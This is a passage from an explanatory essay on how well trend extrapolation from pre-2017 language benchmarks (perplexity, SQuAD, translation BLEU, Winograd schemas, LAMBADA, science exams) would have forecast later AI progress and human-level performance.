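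However, OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on large collections of outside text, so their Penn Treebank scores reflect both a better method and far more training data. Researchers normally train each network only on the benchmark's own million words and then measure its perplexity on the test articles. Every network learns from the same text, so they can compare methods. *Transformer-VQ* (2023) still followed this rule, limiting its main comparisons to models that used no extra data and were not updated during the test.

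OpenAI tested both models zero-shot, which made their task harder in one respect. They could not adapt to the benchmark's subject matter or its odd placeholders beforehand, whereas networks are usually trained on a million words in the same style as the test.

The models also divide text differently. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict tokens, which may be words or fragments of words, while the older networks predicted whole words. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that this choice directly affects perplexity. Researchers can convert the result to perplexity per word, but comparisons that skip this step can mislead. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a study of 19 language models, found that differences in how models divide text changed perplexity by up to 21.6 percent. An effect of that size could not explain most of the 61 percent fall from 52.4 to 20.5. Larger models and training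 on outside text are much more likely reasons.

The rule against outside text held the amount of training text fixed in the Penn Treebank series, and increasing that amount was one of the main things researchers did next. Someone who extended the series correctly would have predicted the next records under the rule but not GPT-3, which was trained on outside text. To see how much more text might help, a forecaster would have had to plot perplexity against the quantity of data instead of the date.

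### When would machines predict text as well as people?

Forecasting when models would predict text as well as humans requires a human baseline, and in 2016 the obvious choice was Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The two main lines through the Wikipedia series reach 1.3 within about three months of the October 2016 record. The steeper line reaches 0.6 in late 2022, and the long line reaches it in early 2030. A forecaster using only Shannon's range could therefore have put human-level prediction anywhere from the end of 2016 to 2030.

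The texts also differ. Shannon used a biography with only letters and spaces, while enwik8 contains unprocessed Wikipedia text. A cleaned version, text8, uses the same 27 symbols as Shannon. Dai and colleagues list a text8 score of 1.29 from a 2016 paper, slightly below Shannon's upper limit. But an encyclopedia may be easier or harder to predict than a biography, and nobody had tested people on text8's test passages for this series.

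In *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) had language models write sentences and asked people how human the sentences seemed, rather than asking people to predict text. The paper appeared a few months after the cutoff, but it is valuable as a forecast that researchers actually made at about that time.

The raters scored each sentence from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). Shen and colleagues gave each model a judgment score, equal to the number of sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0. Lower perplexity corresponded closely to a higher judgment score. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to this relationship and extended it to the score expected of human writing, which it reached at a perplexity of about 12. They concluded that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research to reach human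 performance.

The estimate of 10 to 20 years by Shen and colleagues agrees with a simple extrapolation from Penn Treebank, where perplexity would take about 16 years to fall from 64 to 12 at the 2014 to 2016 rate. This is only a rough check, because they used One Billion Word, a larger collection of news sentences, but it suggests that their estimate was a reasonable reading of the trend in 2017. Yet three years later GPT-3 was writing fluent passages, at a Penn Treebank perplexity well above 12.

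Others later quoted 12 as the perplexity of human readers. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, trace the comparison with GPT-3's 20.5 to a 2020 presentation, which implied that people were still well ahead. They object that the two figures come from different texts, but consider this a small problem because GPT-2 does only slightly worse on One Billion Word than on Penn Treebank. Their more serious objection is that the best model in the original study was a small LSTM, so the cubic curve had to be extrapolated far beyond the data to reach human writing. A cubic that fits the data well can still bend sharply outside their range.

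The comparison also confuses writing natural sentences with predicting the next word. Shen and colleagues estimated the perplexity at which a model's sentences would pass for human, but did not measure how well people predict text. Someone who writes perfectly natural sentences may be poor at guessing which words another writer will choose.

Shlegeris and colleagues therefore tested people directly, on web pages from the OpenWebText collection. In the first experiment, 60 participants read the beginning of a text and guessed the next token, then saw the right answer before guessing the following one. The participants were staff and advisers of an AI research lab or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They were right in 29 percent of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, although the team's earlier blog post gives 49 percent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model less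 than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, did better than every participant.

Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26 to 32 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues that used a podcast transcript. In that study, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time, and GPT-2's guesses were right 36 percent of the time.

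Some of the gap may arise because models split words in ways unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were complete words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people struggled with word fragments or because the filter removed rare names that models predict better than people do.

Accuracy on the first guess is not perplexity, which depends on the probability given to the right answer. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment estimated them from simpler judgments. Each of 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that GPT-2 had produced, and chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given candidate was right. These answers show how much more likely a person finds one token than another. If h(x) is the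 probability a person gives to token x, and y is the true token, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)],

where the sum covers every possible token x. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens, choosing likely ones more often and correcting for that choice.

By this measure, too, people did worse than a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because it comes from only 120 pairs of passages and correct answers, and the estimate assumes that all participants would give the same probabilities. Some participants also found the scoring confusing. Perplexity rises steeply with overconfidence, so a person with a good sense of what comes next can still get a very bad score by stating probabilities badly. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that this probably raised their estimate.

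Their results also disagree with Shannon's. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the earlier blog post, the team converts his 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter into a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token and finds that people do worse. They suggest that Shannon's volunteers may have been better or more practiced, and note that he used a different book and method. A range of 7 to 60 is too wide to settle how people compare with language models, since both small and large models fall within it.

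The first experiment is strong evidence that ordinary people, even with a few hours of practice, guess the next token less accurately than a small modern language model. It is weaker evidence of what people understand. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may win because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but predicted text less well, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. If their measurements are right, models overtook people at prediction before they could match them at writing, and the date when they overtook people at prediction would have been a poor guide to when they would match them at writing.

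## Reading comprehension and translation scores

Researchers before 2017 also used more direct tests of language ability than next-word prediction. They asked systems questions about a passage or had them translate one. Most of the reading tests were so new that a forecaster at the end of 2016 had less than two years of scores to extrapolate from.

### Five reading tests

MCTest (2013) consists of 660 short stories at a seven-year-old's level, each with four multiple-choice questions. In *Lecture 10*, Manning (2019) gives the story of Alyssa, who travels to Miami to see friends but stops at the beach first. The question is why she went to Miami, and the right answer is "To visit some friends".

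CNN/Daily Mail (2015) is far larger because researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, generated its questions automatically. Articles on the two news sites came with bullet-point summaries. To make a question, the researchers removed one name from a bullet point, and a system had to find the missing name in the article. They also replaced every name with a numbered marker. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives the example "producer _____ will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says". The article shows that the producer is ent193.

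The Children's Book Test (2015) takes 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the last one. In an invented example, 20 sentences about a fox stealing a goose are followed by "The farmer ran after the ___".

Facebook's bAbI (2015) has 20 kinds of simple reasoning puzzle, written in artificial text with a vocabulary of one or two hundred words. For example, John is in the playground, Bob is in the office, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is, and the answer is the playground.

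The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in June 2016, contains 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a paragraph containing the phrase "falls under gravity".

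For each test, the table shows the first score that Eckersley and Nasser list and the best score by the end of 2016. SQuAD's first score comes from its own paper.

| Test | First score (percent) | Best by the end of 2016 (percent) | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, 500-story set | 63.3 (October 2013) | 71.0 (March 2016) | 30 |
| bAbI, 10,000 training examples per task | 93.3 (February 2015) | 99.7 (December 2016) | 22 |
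| CNN | 63.8 (June 2015) | 77.9 (December 2016) | 18 |
| Daily Mail | 69.0 (June 2015) | 80.9 (December 2016) | 18 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 71.0 (March 2016) | 74.9 (December 2016) | 9 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 68.9 (March 2016) | 71.9 (December 2016) | 9 |
| SQuAD, F1 score | 51.0 (June 2016) | 81.3 (December 2016) | 6 |

Only MCTest's scores cover more than two years. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, when 18 months of history are used to forecast six years ahead, uncertainty about the trend's slope accounts for four-fifths of the error variance.

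The amount of training data also changes the trend. With 10,000 training examples for each kind of puzzle, systems had almost solved bAbI by December 2016, but with 1,000 examples, none had beaten the 93.6 percent reached in June 2015.

### When would a system match people on SQuAD?

SQuAD has two measures. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a person gave. The F1 score also gives credit for partly correct answers. If P is the share of the system's words that appear in the human answer, and R is the share of the human answer's words that the system found, then

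F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a person answered "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so two of the system's four remaining words match and P is 1/2. The system's answer contains both words of the human answer, so R is 1. The F1 score is 2/3, while the exact match score is 0. Each question has several human answers, and only the closest one counts.

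The 51.0 in the table is the score of a baseline that Rajpurkar and colleagues built, a simple statistical model with hand-designed features. Eckersley and Nasser list neural networks at 80.4 on 4 November 2016 and 81.3 on 13 December. The human F1 score on Stanford's official SQuAD leaderboard is 91.2.

Scores rose by 30.3 points in the 180 days from mid-June to 13 December 2016. If they had kept rising at that rate, they would have gained the remaining 10 points in 59 days and matched the human score in February 2017. From 4 November to 13 December, scores rose by only 0.87 points in 39 days. At that slower rate, they would have needed another 445 days and reached the human score in March 2018. A system first passed the human score on 26 September 2018.

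The next table shows the same calculation for the three exact match scores (40.4, 71.6 and 73.8) and for the lower human scores in the original paper.

| Human score | Line from June 2016 | Line from November 2016 | First system above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 77.0 (original paper) | December 2016 | February 2017 | July 2017 |
| Exact match, 82.3 (leaderboard) | January 2017 | May 2017 | January 2018 |
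| F1, 86.8 (original paper) | January 2017 | August 2017 | November 2017 |
| F1, 91.2 (leaderboard) | February 2017 | March 2018 | September 2018 |

All eight forecasts are too early, by 7 to 20 months for the lines from June and by 3 to 8 months for the lines from November. One of the June forecasts had already failed at the cutoff, since no system had reached an exact match score of 77.0 by the end of December 2016.

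A forecaster had good reason to distrust the June lines. The first score on a new benchmark often comes from its creators, who have not spent long trying to beat it, so some of the early progress comes from other researchers making better use of existing methods. This had just happened on CNN/Daily Mail, where the record on the CNN questions rose by 11.6 points in the first nine months and by 2.5 points in the next nine. Rajpurkar and colleagues correctly expected the rest of the gap on SQuAD to be harder to close.

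The predictions are very accurate when the error is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which also worked for ImageNet. A line from November on that scale predicts an F1 score of 88.0 for the end of 2017, when the record was 88.2. It reaches the human score of 91.2 on 23 September 2018, three days before a system passed it.

This accuracy is mostly luck. The same method applied to exact match reaches the human score in June 2017, six months too early. The line also depends on two scores 39 days apart, and the date of the later one is doubtful. Eckersley and Nasser date it 13 December 2016, based on the paper that describes the system, *Multi-Perspective Context Matching for Machine Comprehension* (2016). Stanford's leaderboard lists it under 24 January 2017, which is after the cutoff, and lists the earlier score under 1 November 2016. With the leaderboard's dates, the straight line reaches 91.2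 in September 2019 instead of March 2018, and the logarithmic line reaches it in November 2020.

Without the doubtful score, the latest record available to a forecaster at the cutoff was from early November. A line through the June and November scores would have reached 91.2 before the end of December 2016, so the forecaster would have known immediately that the line was wrong.

### Which human score?

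The human scores on SQuAD come from comparing online workers' answers with each other, not from people sitting the test as a system does. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each question, treated the second as the human attempt, and compared it with the others. This gave an F1 score of 86.8 on the test questions and 90.5 on the development questions, which researchers use to tune their systems. *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rajpurkar, 2017) lists a human score of 91.2 on the test questions by April 2017.

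*NewsQA* (November 2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used a different procedure and reports a much lower human F1 score of 80.7 on SQuAD. Systems passed that score in December 2016 or January 2017, when one reached 81.3. They passed the original paper's human score of 86.8 in November 2017 and the leaderboard's 91.2 in September 2018. The date when systems overtook people therefore varies by up to 21 months, depending on the baseline.

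The date question requires a human baseline from before the cutoff, so 86.8 is the better target. The straight line from November forecasts that score three months too early, and the logarithmic line less than six weeks too early. Both would count as good forecasts if the date of the December score were certain.

The comparison also slightly favors machines. A system's answer can match any of the three or more human answers, while the human answer being scored had one fewer to match. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people mostly differed over whether to include inessential words, as in the monsoon example, and rarely over the answer itself. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can therefore pass the human score partly by learning where people usually begin and end a phrase.

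The leaderboard also shows an early benefit from pretraining. In September 2017 a system from the Allen Institute for AI had an F1 score of 81.0. In November the institute entered a version with ELMo, which represents words using a language model pretrained on general text, and scored 85.8. A combination of several such models scored 87.4 and was the first entry above 86.8. The gain from ELMo was large for a single system, but other teams' combined models had already reached 86.4, so the record rose by only one point and someone watching only the records would hardly have noticed the change in method.

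Google's BERT, which relied much more heavily on pretraining, entered on 5 October 2018 and scored 93.2. An entry from Microsoft had passed the human score nine days earlier.

### Did higher scores mean better reading?

A forecaster had evidence before the cutoff that CNN/Daily Mail scores would soon stop rising. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning sorted 100 of the CNN questions by hand according to what a reader needed to answer them.

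| Kind of question | Number | Answered correctly by their neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in the question and the article | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence says the same thing in other words | 41 | 39 |
| Only a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Needs several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Error by the software that replaced the names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 | 1 |

The team considered the 25 questions in the last two rows practically unanswerable, so accuracy could not rise much above 75 percent except by lucky guesses. Their network guessed four of the 25 correctly, which suggests a ceiling of about 79 percent. Because this estimate is based on only 100 questions, the true ceiling could easily be several points higher or lower.

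Extending the trend in the logarithm of the CNN error to the end of 2018 gives a score of 89 percent, well above that ceiling. The first record after the cutoff was 78.6 percent, in March 2017. Unlike with ImageNet, a forecaster at the cutoff could have read about the faulty questions and predicted a plateau.

In the same analysis, only two questions needed information from more than one sentence. A simple classifier using features such as word matches and how often a name appears got 67.9 percent of the CNN test questions right, beating every result in DeepMind's original paper. The high scores mainly showed that systems could find one relevant sentence and recognize a paraphrase.

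The best evidence on SQuAD came after the cutoff. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to each paragraph without changing the correct answer. For a question about which team won Super Bowl 50, the added sentence might name the winner of a different game with a similar title. The additions did not mislead people, but the average F1 score of 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. When Jia and Liang also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four systems fell to 7 percent.

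The score of 75 had therefore depended heavily on the paragraphs seldom containing a tempting wrong answer. The researchers chose their additions to cause mistakes, so the score of 36 percent does not estimate how the systems would do on ordinary text, but a reader who understood the question would not have lost half their marks.

Every question in SQuAD also had an answer in the paragraph, so systems could choose the most promising phrase without judging whether it answered the question. To remove this shortcut, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not. SQuAD 2.0, the resulting test, requires systems to recognize these questions and decline to answer them. Manning's example of an unanswerable question is "When did Genghis Khan kill Great Khan?", to which a Microsoft system replied "1234".

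A strong system with an F1 score of 86 percent on the original SQuAD test scored only 66 percent on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the new test questions have no answer, so a program that never answered anything would score about 50 percent. Yet by March 2019, less than ten months after the first results, a system based on BERT had passed the human score of 89.5 percent. Researchers quickly overcame the weakness that SQuAD 2.0 exposed once they had training examples and pretrained models.

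Manning declared the original SQuAD solved in early 2019 but listed what it left out. None of its questions require counting or a yes-or-no answer, and almost none require combining several facts. He also showed BERT answering "Ming dynasty" when asked which dynasty came before the Yuan, although the Ming came after it. Extending the trend in SQuAD scores could predict scores on SQuAD-style questions, but those scores overstated how well systems could read.

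The reading tests also offered little evidence on the generality question. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) came closest in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, setting records on both SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail with one network design, but they had to train it separately on each test's examples. DeepMind had replaced the names in the CNN/Daily Mail articles to prevent systems from answering with general knowledge or a language model. This made sense for a test of reading, but it also excluded the main advantages of later general systems.

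### Translation

The longest-running series in this group measures translation. The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, publishes news articles with professional translations, and researchers compare their systems' output with these. The usual measure, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words the two translations share:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the system's translation that also appear in the professional one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. B is a penalty for translations shorter than the professional one, and equals 1 when the lengths match.

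If the professional translation is "The minister left Paris on Monday" and a system writes "The minister left Paris on Tuesday", the four shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which give a BLEU score of 76. Another system writes "On Monday the minister left Paris", which is correct but scores only 60, because its shares are 1, 4/5, 1/2 and 1/3. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which reduces the effect of such cases, but the score still measures similarity to one translator's wording. Eckersley and Nasser note that Google relied on human judges to decide whether its systems had improved, but such judgments are expensive and hard to replicate.

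The listed scores for English to French translation are 37.0 in February 2014 and 39.9 in September 2016, when Google introduced a new neural translation system. A line through these two results rises by 1.1 points a year and predicts 40.7 for June 2017. The Transformer paper reported 41.0 that month, and a later revision raised the figure to 41.8. The trend's prediction was 0.3 points below the original result, while a prediction of no change would have been 1.1 points too low.

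The comparison works only for single models. Eckersley and Nasser leave out the 41.2 that Google reported for a combination of several models in September 2016. Starting from that score, the line predicts 42.3 for June 2017, but the best combination by then had scored 41.3, in May. As with Penn Treebank, mixing single and combined models changes the forecast.

For English to German, the record was 20.7 in 2014 and 26.3 in September 2016. A straight line through those two scores predicts 27.8 for June 2017, and the Transformer scored 28.4. This forecast was also close, but it is less impressive because the whole increase came in one step after July 2016, when the best listed score was still 20.7.

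The trend predicted the Transformer's French score well because that score was an ordinary improvement. A forecaster could not have told from the 41.0 that this design mattered more than its predecessors. Its more important advantage was speed. The system trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using a small fraction of the computation that earlier systems needed. BLEU does not measure training computation, so the series gave no sign that researchers could now practically train a model on far more text.

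## Winograd schemas, LAMBADA and science exams

The translation tests gave a forecaster at least two scores to extrapolate from. Researchers had also designed tests that they hoped no system could pass without common sense or an understanding of a whole passage, but in 2016 these showed little or no trend. By the end of 2019, models pretrained on general text scored much higher on three of them.

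### How a Winograd schema works

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with ambiguous pronouns. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The word "it" means the trophy, but if we replace "large" with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains an early example. To interpret both sentences correctly, a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

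Using pairs blocks many shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". The examiners use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so this program has exactly a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, as does any other rule that ignores the word that changes.

Levesque ruled out pairs in which the changed word gave the answer away. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills cannot be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails because "racecar" often appears with "fast", so a program could answer by counting how often words occur together.

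Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study that found 37 of these could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" appears with roofs far more often than with trees. A program that solved those 37 and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57 percent.

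### The contest of July 2016

The first contest took place on 11 July 2016, according to the project's website, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. NYU's *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* required a team to score 90 percent in each of two rounds to win the $25,000 grand prize. The first round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns, most of them from published books. Such pronouns are easier to collect than Winograd schemas because they need no matching sentence. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". The second round would have used Winograd schemas.

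*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that four teams entered six systems. Two systems from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China had the best score, 58.3 percent, and the worst score was 31.7 percent. The top score had been 48.3 percent before the organizers corrected unexpected punctuation in the question files, which Liu's systems had mishandled. Charlie Ortiz, one of the organizers, told IEEE Spectrum that random guessing would have scored 44 percent. That is below 50 because some questions have more than two possible answers. No team qualified for the second round, so the organizers never held it. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), reports that 21 people tested on a larger set of questions gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time.

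The winning score of 58.3 percent is weak evidence that any system had learned something useful. A program that guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 35 of the 60 questions right. If six programs guess independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent.

A single contest provides only one data point, which is not enough to show a trend. Older results would not have helped. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2015 system that scored 69 percent on a selected subset of the schemas but did no better than chance when other researchers tried it on a different subset. Comparing that 69 percent with the contest's 58 percent would have suggested that machines were getting worse at common sense.

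### From near chance to 90 percent

In June 2018 two Google researchers showed that a language model could answer the questions without any special knowledge of pronouns. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked which version made the rest of the sentence more likely. For the trophy example, their program compares

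P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

with

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

and chooses the candidate with the higher probability. They also tried comparing the probabilities of the two complete sentences, but the result then depends partly on how common each candidate noun is. One of their networks scored 53.8 percent with complete sentences and 56.4 percent with the endings alone.

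Trinh and Le combined 14 networks and scored 63.7 percent on the 273 sentences, compared with a previous best of 52.8 percent. They had trained four of the networks on web documents chosen because their wording overlapped with the test questions, though the documents did not supply the answers. An earlier combination without those four scored 61.5 percent, so most of the gain came from ordinary text. The table continues the series with scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected.

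| Date | System | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Liu's neural network | 52.8 |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 language models | 63.7 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on pronoun questions | 70.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun questions | 72.5 |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with no training on pronoun questions | 88.3 |

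RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on much more text. WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, written by paid online workers. Its creators filtered the set to keep systems from passing the test by exploiting accidental patterns. They trained groups of simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removed sentences that more than 75 percent of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until 12,282 sentences remained.

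WinoGrande was more useful for training than as a lasting challenge for models. RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on it in 2019, compared with 94 percent for people, and by 2021 another pretrained model had reached 91.3 percent. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of its sentences break Levesque's rules. One sentence says that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths were square, which gives the answer in the question. More than half of the filtered sentences lack their matching twin, which was the main guard against shortcuts.

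The jump from 72.5 to 90.1 percent came with both a better model and a large new training set, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. GPT-3's result is more informative because it shows that a large enough model could come within two points of the record without any training on pronoun questions.

The form of the question also made a big difference to scores. GLUE, a collection of language tests released in 2018, rewrote Winograd schemas as true-or-false questions, and systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. When Kocijan's team turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns and trained BERT on similar examples, BERT got 74.7 percent right. A score at chance level can therefore mean that researchers have not yet found a good way to put the question to the model.

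Whether RoBERTa and GPT-3 matched people on Winograd schemas depends on which human score is used. In most tests, people scored between 92 and 96 percent, including 92.1 percent on 143 of the standard sentences. One study reports 86.5 percent on the full 273 but doesn't describe its method. Both models scored above 86.5 percent and below 92.1 percent.

### What the creators concluded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They had wanted a task that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense, and they think it met only the first two aims. They say their main mistake was to assume that machines would need common sense to interpret pronouns because people use it to do so.

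In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in writing that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques without any understanding. Others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, but the organizers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark explanations. In later tests, systems that could choose the right noun often failed to pick out the correct reason for it.

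Kocijan and colleagues also cite Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking from training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly. This is a serious objection to the systems they examined, which were all trained on labeled examples. It doesn't directly apply to GPT-3's 88.3 percent, but the schemas had been on the web for years by 2020, so a model trained on web text could have seen some of them.

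The collection also covers only a small part of common sense. Only one schema involves reasoning about what someone else believes, and almost none involve practical crafts or farming.

*Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (Walid S., 2018) replied to Trinh and Le that methods based on data could not be serious models of commonsense reasoning. The later scores refute this claim if it means that such methods could not resolve the pronouns, but they don't settle whether the models reason as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which covers models up to about 2022, argues that high scores are poor proof of common sense, though this doesn't prove that the models lack it. Someone who had correctly forecast the 90 percent score would therefore have predicted how well models resolve pronouns, but not necessarily whether they have common sense.

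### LAMBADA

LAMBADA, released in June 2016, asks a system to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In one example, Julia tells a man that she has already focused on her friend and that he just has to click the shutter. The passage ends with him throwing away his cigarette and taking the ___. The missing word is "camera". Readers can guess it from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

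Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, filtered passages in several steps to ensure this:

1. Four simple language models tried each passage. The team discarded it if any model gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more, about 1 in 570.
2. One person read the whole passage and guessed the word. If the guess was right, a second person did the same.
3. If both were right, up to ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in only if all of them failed.

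About one in 25 of the passages shown to people were kept, for a total of 10,022. Paperno and colleagues then tested several kinds of language model, each trained on more than 200 million words from other novels. None got more than 0.1 percent right. Choosing a random capitalized word from the passage got 7.3 percent right, because almost half of the answers are names.

These scores would have misled a forecaster about how weak the models were. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, an LSTM predicted the last word correctly 21.9 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent on LAMBADA. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models were "bound to fail on it by design". If researchers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, those models will score close to zero regardless of their other abilities.

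Accuracy scores near zero also hide differences between systems. The best of the original models on LAMBADA, a word-counting model that kept track of words already used in the passage, had a perplexity of 768, while the worst had 16,318. Their accuracies were 0.1 and 0 percent. A drop in perplexity from 16,318 to 768 would be a large improvement, but it would hardly show in a series that recorded only correct answers.

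By 2019 the scores were much higher. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) lists 56.25 percent for a variant of the Transformer and 63.24 percent for the largest version of GPT-2, compared with an estimated 86 percent for people. Some of these scores come from an easier form of the test. *Universal Transformers* (2018) distinguishes between predicting the word freely and treating LAMBADA as reading comprehension, where a system picks its answer from the words in the passage. The passage contains the answer more than 80 percent of the time and averages only 75 words and punctuation marks, whereas the models in the original tests had to choose from a vocabulary of 60,000. Changing the format could therefore raise the score sharply even if models were no better at predicting text.

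Eckersley and Nasser list LAMBADA as unsolved in their 2017 notebook. The results in the original LAMBADA paper all have the same date, so they don't show a trend. A trend line on the log-odds scale also can't start from a score of exactly zero, because zero has no finite value on that scale.

### School science exams

The Allen Institute for AI ran a competition from October 2015 to February 2016 in which programs answered multiple-choice science questions for eighth graders, who are about 13 years old. One question was how city administrators can encourage energy conservation, and the options were to lower parking fees, build larger parking lots, make gasoline cheaper, or make buses and subways cheaper. A program had to connect cheaper fares with fewer car journeys, and fewer car journeys with lower fuel use.

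*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. To stop people from answering by hand, the organizers hid the 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 fake ones. Guessing scores 25 percent, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 percent. The best program scored 59.31 percent, and the next two were about a percentage point behind.

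All three winners relied mainly on searching text for words from the question and its possible answers. The first-place winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that search alone could score up to 55 percent. The winners agreed that scores of 80 percent or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

Unlike the Winograd and LAMBADA results, these scores were well above chance, so a forecaster could infer that machines had made real progress. The three winners used similar methods and finished close together, which also suggested that easy gains from search were running out. The competition ran only once, so there was no second date with which to measure a trend.

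The Allen Institute also had its own system, Aristo. Eckersley and Nasser list its scores on questions without diagrams as 61.3 percent for elementary school and 57.9 percent for middle school. On questions with diagrams, it scored 36.3 and 34.3 percent. The notebook gives only one score for each kind of question, so it shows no trend. The competition's 59.3 and Aristo's 57.9 shouldn't be joined into one either, because the two systems answered different sets of questions. The closest evidence of a trend is in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, where Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) remark that Aristo had scored well below 50 percent on fourth-grade questions when the project began in 2014.

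In 2019 Aristo scored 91.6 percent on eighth-grade questions from the New York Regents exams and more than 83 percent on twelfth-grade questions. It combined eight methods, but the two based on BERT and RoBERTa accounted for most of its success. These methods searched a collection of texts for sentences related to the question, then gave the pretrained model those sentences, the question and one possible answer. The model scored how well that answer fit. Aristo's developers had trained both models further on school reading tests and science questions.

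Clark and colleagues checked several ways the score could be misleading. Aristo averaged 93.3 percent on three eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019 that were not in its data. A version that saw only the possible answers, without the question, got 38 percent right across all the question sets, so the answers alone revealed little about which one was correct. When the team added four wrong answers chosen to fool the system, its scores fell by about 10 percent, much less than the reading systems' scores fell when Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD.

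However, Aristo attempted only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade Regents questions.

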